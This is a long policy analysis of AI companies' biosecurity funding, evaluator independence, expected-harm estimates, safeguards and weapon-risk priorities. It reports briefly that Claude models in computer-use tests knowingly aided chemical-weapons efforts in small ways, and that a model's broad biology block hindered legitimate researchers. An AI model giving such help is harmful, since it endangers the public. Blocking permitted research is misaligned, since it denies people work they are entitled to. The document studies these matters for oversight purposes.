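At least three of the 11 projects concern biosecurity. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can do tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Faculty, another Anthropic contractor, is automating red teaming for biological risks. The California Institute of Technology is developing a way to detect dangerous proteins that imitate known ones. The Forum doesn't publish individual grant amounts, but three average grants would total about $1.4 million. It also doesn't publish how much of the fund came from companies rather than philanthropies.

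The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, and the firm Nemesys Insights' set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. This is a sensible use of pooled money because every developer needs such tests and sharing them makes results easier to compare. However, Anthropic had already found the virology test too easy for its models by May 2025. Developers will need harder versions as models improve, and a single grant for one test cannot pay for those.

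The Meridian Institute managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, then took over, so the money for research into the dangers of their products no longer goes through a separate organisation. The Forum says narrow projects aimed at urgent problems will receive the "remaining funds", wording that suggests it was not expecting a large new round of donations.

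### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest pledges so far are to the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

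The lab can therefore count on about a third of the advertised sum for scientists, buildings and equipment. If it used the whole offer, it would use two pounds' worth of AI for every pound it spent on anything else. Few biology laboratories would choose to do that, so some of the credits may go unused. The offer is more useful if much of OpenAI's share is computing power that the lab can use to train or run its own models, but the announcement gives no breakdown of that share. Anthropic's technical support could also be valuable, because engineers who understand a model are hard to hire.

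The value of the pledges also depends on how long they last, since the same sum is much less generous over ten years than over three. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the announcement gave no period for the government's £100 million and named no director, site or start date. She also notes that Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, had pledged $250 million to British AI safety research earlier that month, again as computing power and not cash.

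Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part. Basecamp will share its models and expertise. Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models, which is weaker than a promise. Neither contribution has a stated value.

Public money also supports related work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets aside £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the companies' models. The new lab relies on the companies' credits but will begin with detection and treatments. This separation is an advantage, though the announcements don't mention it, because the lab's first tasks don't include judging the companies that support it.

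Even so, the government and its suppliers are close. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, welcomed the lab on the company's behalf. He used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*; the sums are in pounds, not euros as the headline says). His move means that the company's negotiators are likely to know the government's side well, but it does not show that Anthropic influenced the plan.

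### Free models for biodefence

OpenAI's access offer to the British lab is part of Rosalind Biodefense, a wider programme that the company launched in May 2026. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to researchers, public-health teams and others working on defences such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and medical countermeasures. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* adds that the company will help them launch their tools, but does not state the value of this support.

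OpenAI also gave several public and non-profit institutions access to the model, but did not say whether they would pay. One, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is examining whether AI can help its scientists find better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to make vaccines against Ebola and other epidemic diseases faster.

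These projects are useful even if no one ever uses AI to make a weapon, because a vaccine works equally well against a natural outbreak. But they don't make OpenAI's models harder to misuse. They also help the company commercially, because it learns what scientists need and respected institutions get used to its products. OpenAI's June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), says the partnerships will produce evidence of how AI can strengthen defences. The plan sets out five areas of work but gives no budget or deadline for any of them.

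Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have a similar programme. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. Besides helping outside groups, the programme aims to stop people from misusing DeepMind's own models.

### Equity and the OpenAI Foundation

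In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that aims to reduce biological risks (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI's Strategic Investments in Biodefense*). A lead investor usually contributes more than the other investors, so OpenAI's own share was probably below $15 million.

The start-up Red Queen Bio can spend OpenAI's investment as it likes, so the money is more flexible than credits. But the investment gives OpenAI a financial interest in the demand for biological defences, and its own models may add to the threat that creates this demand. The amount is far too small to affect how OpenAI builds its models. The financial interest could matter more if Red Queen Bio sold a defence that OpenAI recommended to governments.

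The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, has announced much larger sums. *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, an Associated Press story in The Hill, reports a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for reducing the risks of AI. The Foundation had not then said how quickly it would spend the money. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over the following year, divided among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and programmes it had yet to announce.

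None of these totals is a budget for biosecurity. The Foundation's first $100 million in life sciences, announced in April 2026, is for preventing and treating diseases such as Alzheimer's, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The resilience programme is more likely to fund work against weapons, and even a small fraction of $1 billion would exceed all the money the AI Safety Fund has had.

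| Date | Giver | Form | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Cash | $6 million over three years | NTI | Biosecurity programme |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Cash | $500,000 | NTI | Work on COVID-19 |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Cash | $1.25 million over two years | NTI | Reducing catastrophic biological risks |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Cash | $7.83 million over three years | NTI | Reducing catastrophic biological risks |
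| Late 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | Cash | Over $10 million | AI Safety Fund | Safety research, including biosecurity |
| 2025 | Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio | Cash | Not stated | Researchers running a laboratory trial | Measuring how much AI helps novices |
| After June 2025 | AI Safety Fund | Cash | Over $5 million among 11 groups | SecureBio, Faculty, California Institute of Technology and others | Tests, red teaming and detection |
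| Nov 2025 | OpenAI and other investors | Equity | $15 million | Red Queen Bio | Reducing biological risks |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Cash | $100 million | Life-science projects | Preventing and treating disease |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Free model use | Not stated | Vetted developers of biodefence tools | Detection, modelling and countermeasures |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Cash and credits | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits among 14 projects | NTI and 13 others | For NTI, sharing information on AI-related biological risks |
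| Oct 2026 | UK government | Cash | £100 million | AI Biosecurity Lab | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Computing, credits and access | £100 million | AI Biosecurity Lab | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Credits, access and technical support | Up to £100 million | AI Biosecurity Lab | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |
| Ongoing | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Partnerships | Not stated | Governments, scientists and biosecurity groups | Preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks |

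The companies' largest pledges are mostly in kind. OpenAI's offer to one British laboratory is worth £100 million at OpenAI's own prices, which Reid gives as $134 million. That is more than 130 times the total cash OpenAI gave the 14 groups in August.

### Whether a funded group can criticise its funder

OpenAI argues in its August announcement that technology companies should not make these choices alone, and that independent groups can "challenge assumptions—including ours". But the announcement mentions no terms that would protect a group that did so, such as full payment of the grant in advance or a right to publish without OpenAI's approval. Severance's comments to Scientific American about the project did not address how NTI would stay independent of a donor.

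The money alone is unlikely to keep NTI quiet, because an average award would be less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant provided each year. But that grant was for three years and would run out in about 2026 unless renewed. If philanthropic support fell, company money could quickly become more important to NTI.

NTI has reasons beyond any grant to stay on good terms with developers. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes a forum it runs that brings developers together with policymakers and biosecurity experts to share good practice. The page for NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* includes someone from Google DeepMind and someone from Sentinel Bio, which helped to pay for the laboratory trial with novices. The forum would achieve little if developers stopped coming. This interest in cooperation is relevant when NTI praises a developer, as it did over the safeguards for ChatGPT agent.

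SecureBio's independence is harder to judge because it has received money from the AI Safety Fund as well as working for Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported gaps in GPT-6 Astra's refusals, and OpenAI published those findings. So a group with financial ties to developers can still report problems with their models, though outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio softened its findings. The $8 million from Open Philanthropy probably helps, because it means SecureBio doesn't rely only on developers for funding.

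Outside groups may depend on developers more for access than for money. A philanthropist can replace a lost grant, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. A company annoyed by a tester could offer less time with the next model or invite somebody else. In its June plan, OpenAI promises to keep supporting independent evaluations and outside access for "trusted biosecurity organizations", but OpenAI decides which organisations it trusts. California's law requires developers to say how far they used outside evaluators, so people might at least notice if a company dropped a critical one.

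The laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded has the best documented safeguards. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not later pick whichever result suited a donor. The Forum also arranged for an independent board of biosafety and national-security experts to review the results, which would determine whether and when they were published. This keeps the decision away from the companies, provided that they don't control who sits on the board, but the Forum does not explain who does. A review meant to catch dangerous details could also delay a result that embarrasses a funder.

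Pooling donations also offers some protection, because a group that criticises OpenAI is less likely to lose its funding if OpenAI is one of several donors to a fund. But the companies share some interests. None would welcome a study that led governments to restrict the whole industry, and the loss of the Meridian Institute makes the fund less independent on such questions.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may not have a financial interest in the company. It is unclear whether a grant or free credits would count as a financial interest. A group that owns no shares would still be worse off financially if Anthropic withdrew its credits and the group had to pay for its own model use.

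The British lab has public funding, so the companies could not close it by leaving, but they could disrupt its work. If its scientists built a detection system around one company's model, they would have to pay for the model or rebuild the system once the credits ran out. Having two large suppliers reduces this risk if the lab designs its tools to work with either. The Cabinet Office has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and non-profit groups, but has not yet said whether people from the supplying companies may join.

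Philanthropic funders also have preferences. Open Philanthropy wrote that it looked for organisations that shared some of its priorities, and in 2017 it hoped that its grant would lead NTI to do some work on global catastrophes. A group that relies on one foundation may therefore neglect problems that don't interest its funder. But a foundation that does not sell AI models has less reason than a developer to mind if a group it funds finds a model dangerous.

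## Whether the effort matches the threat

Whether AI developers do enough about weapons misuse depends on the measure. One measure compares the money they spend with the harm it might prevent. Another compares the strength of a model's safeguards with the danger of what the model can do. A third is whether chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats each get a sensible share of attention. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another.

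### The expected cost of a novel weapon

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For novel weapons, Anthropic described a chain of three unlikely events in February: a well-resourced group tries to design such a weapon, the group succeeds, and somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. It gave no numbers at the time. According to thezvi, the August risk report puts the chance of an attempt at 1 to 10% for each group, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is released at 5 to 20% per decade. The report also cites totals of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

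thezvi asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind, and the arithmetic suggests about ten. For one group, the low ends multiply to 1 in 200,000 (1% × 1% × 5%) and the high ends to 1 in 500 (10% × 10% × 20%). Ten such groups give 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which are the two totals.

A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the value of lives and health lost. A 0.2% annual chance of a loss that size gives an expected loss of about $32 billion a year. Other assumptions give very different answers.

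| Assumptions | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at the low end | 0.0005% | $16 trillion | $80 million |
| Average over the ranges | About 0.017% | $16 trillion | About $2.6 billion |
| Every step at the high end | 0.2% | $16 trillion | $32 billion |
| High end, three of the ten groups certain to try | 0.74% | $16 trillion | About $118 billion |
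| High end, ten times the damage of COVID-19 | 0.2% | $160 trillion | $320 billion |

The average in the second row assumes that the three steps are independent and that, within a range, a value between 1 and 2% is as likely as one between 5 and 10%. It is far below $32 billion because the three values are unlikely to all be at the high end of their ranges.

thezvi thinks that even the high end is too low. He points out that Anthropic itself believes some states already run secret programmes, which makes 1 to 10% look like an odd estimate for the chance of an attempt. The fourth row shows how much this could matter. Anthropic could reply that a programme making known weapons is not necessarily trying to design one worse than any in history. thezvi also finds the chance of use "crazy low", especially for accidents, and here he has history on his side. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military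 laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people, and the Soviet government denied for years that it had happened.

The loss is uncertain too. The Institute for Progress gives a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, which would put the high-end figure at $20 billion to $44 billion a year. That range covers only one country, so the worldwide cost must have been higher. According to thezvi, Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, though it thinks a pathogen alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

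### The part of the risk due to AI

The $32 billion is the cost of the whole risk, much of which would exist without AI. Anthropic treats AI's share as a separate question, which depends on how much a model helps an attacker and what the attacker would have done otherwise. If AI made a catastrophe 10% more likely, it would account for one-eleventh of the total, or about $2.9 billion a year at the high end. If AI doubled the chance, it would account for half, or $16 billion.

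One company's share of the risk is even smaller, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model. But every developer could use that excuse, so a company that wants to know whether the industry is doing enough has to look at the combined risk.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report that Anthropic cites, directly estimates AI's contribution to the risk from a different kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six estimates: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of people who would then die (about 2.5 million).

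Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a fairly complex virus, and that it helps attackers write plans that an expert panel would call satisfactory. Without new safeguards, he estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. These estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the annual chance is 0.02 to 1.4% before the change and 0.15 to 13% after it. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave slightly lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had his report when they made their estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

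Righetti's forecast of $100 billion assumes a 10-percentage-point gain from AI, which the models of mid-2025 probably could not provide. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, slightly fewer novices finished the central tasks with AI than without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the assumed gain. However, the trial imitated only part of the work, and newer models may help more.

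### What developers spend

No developer publishes its budget for CBRN work, the number of specialists it employs, the cost of testing its models for weapons risks or the revenue it gives up by turning biologists away. The best clue comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's models. Anthropic has since changed the classifiers repeatedly, partly to make them cheaper.

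Judging by that figure, the largest expense appears to be computing, not salaries. Suppose a developer employed 100 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each a year, or $50 million in total. If it also spent $20 billion a year on running its models, and classifiers took 2% of that, the classifiers would cost $400 million. These inputs are guesses, but the specialists would cost less than the classifiers unless the guesses were badly wrong.

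Either sum would be small next to the companies' income. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The imaginary team of 100 would cost less than a tenth of 1% of that. Capital budgets are larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly 70,000 times what the AI Safety Fund has received since it began. These ratios show that developers could afford to spend much more, but not how much they should spend, because a company doesn't become twice as dangerous when its sales double.

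The treaty bodies have far less money than Anthropic. The OPCW, which employs the chemical weapons inspectors, has a budget of roughly €85 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva, and its member states spend roughly $2 million a year on the unit and their meetings. Anthropic's revenue is several hundred times the OPCW's budget, and its pledge of up to £100 million in credits and other help to one British laboratory is worth more, at Anthropic's prices, than the OPCW's annual budget. The comparison shows how little the world pays for international checks, particularly on biological weapons. National governments spend much more on biodefence than they give to either body, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI companies are now the main defence against these weapons.

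Suppose safeguards cost the whole industry $500 million a year and halve AI's share of the risk. If AI accounts for one-eleventh of the $32 billion, they prevent losses of about $1.5 billion a year, well above their cost. If the total is $2.6 billion, they prevent only about $120 million and cost more than they save. Including lone attackers could reverse that result. If the true figure for them were only a tenth of Righetti's $100 billion, halving it would save $5 billion a year. The financial case for safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether models will enable lone attackers, and much less on states and other well-funded groups, at least on Anthropic's estimates of how rarely such groups would succeed.

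### Whether safeguards match what models can do

The safeguards against novices seem roughly proportionate where they are in use. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs before anyone had shown that a model could take a beginner through the whole process, and Anthropic blocked too much at the launch of Fable 5 by its own later standard. Anthropic's contractor platforms went eleven months without classifiers, but this was a failure to apply the safeguards rather than a sign that the company had chosen weak ones.

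Safeguards do less to stop well-funded experts. In February, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover everything that someone designing a novel weapon might ask about, because the company feared holding back useful life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would "pass a cost-benefit test" for society as a whole. The argument is fair, because vaccine designers and weapon designers need much of the same help. But the decision left protection weakest against the attackers who could do the most damage. The wider block on Fable 5 later narrowed that gap, but it also hindered the researchers Anthropic had been worried about.

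A state-backed expert group could also steal the model. Anthropic does not claim it can prevent that and, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it says no other frontier developer can either. In February it recommended that models above its threshold for novel weapons have security roughly in line with RAND's "SL4", a level that should withstand most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic places all its models below that threshold, so by its own rules none needs such security yet.

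Better security could take years to build, though, and according to the commentary, Anthropic expects theft to become a bigger problem. The company keeps adding computing providers, some with weaker security than others, and closing easier routes, for example by checking customers more strictly, makes stealing the weights more attractive. In July, its defences against distillation protected only Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, they clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed.

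If a model crossed CB-2 before the security was ready, Anthropic would have to hold the model back or accept protection it considers too weak. This is the clearest case of effort lagging behind capability, and spending more on classifiers would not help.

### Past attacks

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have never caused a mass-casualty disaster with a biological one. In 1984 members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made about 750 people ill, but nobody died. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. In 2001 somebody posted bacterial spores to journalists and politicians in the United States and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

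Aum Shinrikyo is the most important case for both sides of the debate to explain. The cult had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, but no known deaths resulted from its biological attempts. Sceptics conclude that money and textbooks are not enough. People who worry about AI answer that the cult lacked experienced advice on why its work kept failing, which a capable model might now provide. The case fits both readings, so deciding between them requires evidence of how well models coach people.

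The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about risks this small. At Righetti's starting estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic started by a lone attacker is about 93%. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance would still be about 61%. The historical record is enough to rule out the idea that such attacks are easy, but not to tell a risk that justifies modest precautions from one several times larger.

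Expert forecasts have also been wrong, or at least too vague to check. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which specialists put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. No catastrophe followed, though insurgents in Iraq did add a toxic industrial gas to several bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack. One quiet period would not refute even a well-defined 50% forecast, but the survey is a reason not to treat a high expert estimate as a measurement.

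### Amodei and the biosecurity researchers

Amodei is among those who think the world is doing too little. He writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his argument that AI may give the most help to disturbed people who want to kill but lack the skill. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but over a few years and across millions of people he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" with casualties that could reach the millions.

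Righetti's model shows how this could be true even if murderous scientists are extremely rare. He assumes that about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus in a given year, and a far smaller share of everyone else. AI raises the danger in his model mainly by increasing the number of people who could engineer a virus and avoid being stopped about elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000.

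A Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts found a similar increase. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk*, the experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with sufficiently capable AI. Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge as a barrier also suggest that AI could raise the risk. thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's high-end figure, 2% per decade, makes this an extremely important risk to contain, and he doubts that governments have learned anything from COVID-19.

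These arguments make a stronger case for taking the risk seriously than for any particular level of spending. Both forecasts depend on the same sort of expert judgement about an event that has never happened. Amodei gives no probability in the passage that Axios quotes, and since he doesn't expect an attack straight away, several years without one would not prove him wrong. Unlike most people who warn of a danger, he could also raise his own company's spending on it immediately. He may think Anthropic already does its part and others don't, but without a published budget, nobody outside the company can tell whether it does.

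### The sceptics

Righetti acknowledges that some experts find talk of AI-assisted biological terrorism speculative. The sceptics' best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which access to AI did not increase the number of novices who finished. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and release the weapon effectively, none of which the trial covered. Most people who want to kill have easier ways to do it. thezvi, who worries about the risk much more than the sceptics do, thinks it likely that nobody will attempt such an attack until well after AI has made it possible.

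However, the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and its estimates for single tasks leaned towards a benefit. Sceptics who still rely on it at the end of 2026 have to assume that several generations of improvement made little difference in the laboratory. That may be true of hand skills, but no trial of the same size has tested it.

Sceptics can also point to the companies' interests. A model that might help to build a weapon sounds powerful, which may impress investors. Warnings about danger also support rules that small competitors would struggle to meet. Anthropic published its September findings on biological misuse shortly before its planned share sale. WDBO (2026) notes that they also came out two days after an Anthropic researcher announced he was resigning over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly. The timing could have helped the company's reputation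 both ahead of the sale and after the resignation.

But hype doesn't explain everything the companies have done. Blocking almost all biology on a flagship model annoys paying customers, classifiers reduce the profit on every answer, and admitting that the classifiers were off for eleven months is bad publicity. Righetti had no model to sell when he made his estimates. The companies' interests justify demanding evidence and outside checks, but not assuming that the danger is invented. Companies that release models with few safeguards have their own interest in saying that the risk is small.

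### Governments and DNA suppliers

Some of the burden of preventing biological misuse may belong with companies that sell made-to-order DNA. An attacker who wants to build a virus normally needs to buy this DNA, and the supplier can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences. Screening works whether the attacker used Claude, a stolen model, a freely downloadable one or no AI at all, while a classifier protects only the model it runs on. As open models improve, screening could remain useful for longer than anything a single AI company does.

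Screening by suppliers is not yet a strong barrier. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled a test order that they should have stopped or questioned. Only governments can require every supplier to screen properly, and only they can provide export controls, disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues for new forms of governance.

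DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons, and a state can avoid it by making its own DNA. AI may also help people get round it. Righetti counts such help as part of the danger, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave an early, if perhaps impractical, example. If a model can weaken a defence that governments run, its developer has to help solve the problem.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the two kinds of defence worked best together. They expected mandatory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on AI models to bring the annual risk back down from 1.5% to about 0.4%. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that doing both may be more useful than arguing over whose job this is. For the next few years, the companies also have an advantage because they can change a classifier in days, while a law on DNA screening has to pass a legislature and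 then reach every supplier.

If a stronger physical barrier prevents more harm per dollar than another round of model testing, a developer that cared only about reducing expected harm would spend part of its safety budget on that barrier. The AI Safety Fund's grant for detecting disguised proteins is a small step in this direction, but none of the companies' larger pledges is mainly for screening.

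### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats

Developers put biology first, and Righetti's figures support that priority by a wide margin. He estimates that, without any help from AI, epidemics started by lone attackers cause about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Chemical attacks would match that only if there were twenty every year, each killing 100 people, and the Tokyo attack killed 13.

The margin is smaller at the bottom of his range, 146 expected deaths a year. One or two serious chemical attacks a year would match that. That is still far more than terrorists have managed, but Iraq's forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the 1980s. Anthropic's argument that an attacker would need many small attacks, and so would probably be caught, applies to terrorists but not to armies.

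Ranking chemistry second is therefore reasonable, but testing it so little is harder to defend. OpenAI uses biology scores as a proxy for chemistry, and only three experts gave Anthropic feedback on chemical weapons for Mythos 5.1. Basic chemistry tests would cost little next to a large biology trial, so even a much smaller risk could justify them. There is also some evidence of a problem. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in certain tests where the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Those tests examined the models' behaviour, not how useful their help was, and Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. But they show that a model can give such help while carrying out a task, which a written chemistry quiz would not test.

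Radiological weapons rank low if threats are measured by deaths, because a dirty bomb would probably kill few people beyond those caught in the explosion. But contamination could close part of a city for months or years. California's law counts $1 billion of damage from a single incident as a catastrophe, and a radiological attack might cause that much without killing 50 people. A company that ranks threats only by casualties would miss this. However, the attacker's main difficulty is getting the material, so it is not obvious that a language model adds much to the danger.

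Nuclear weapons could do more damage than any chemical attack, but the materials are hard to get, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the regular tests for misuse by individuals and small groups. The remaining worry is a state that is short of expertise, and both companies look to the US government for help with that risk. This is probably the right division of labour, but it means the public cannot judge whether the effort on nuclear weapons is proportionate.
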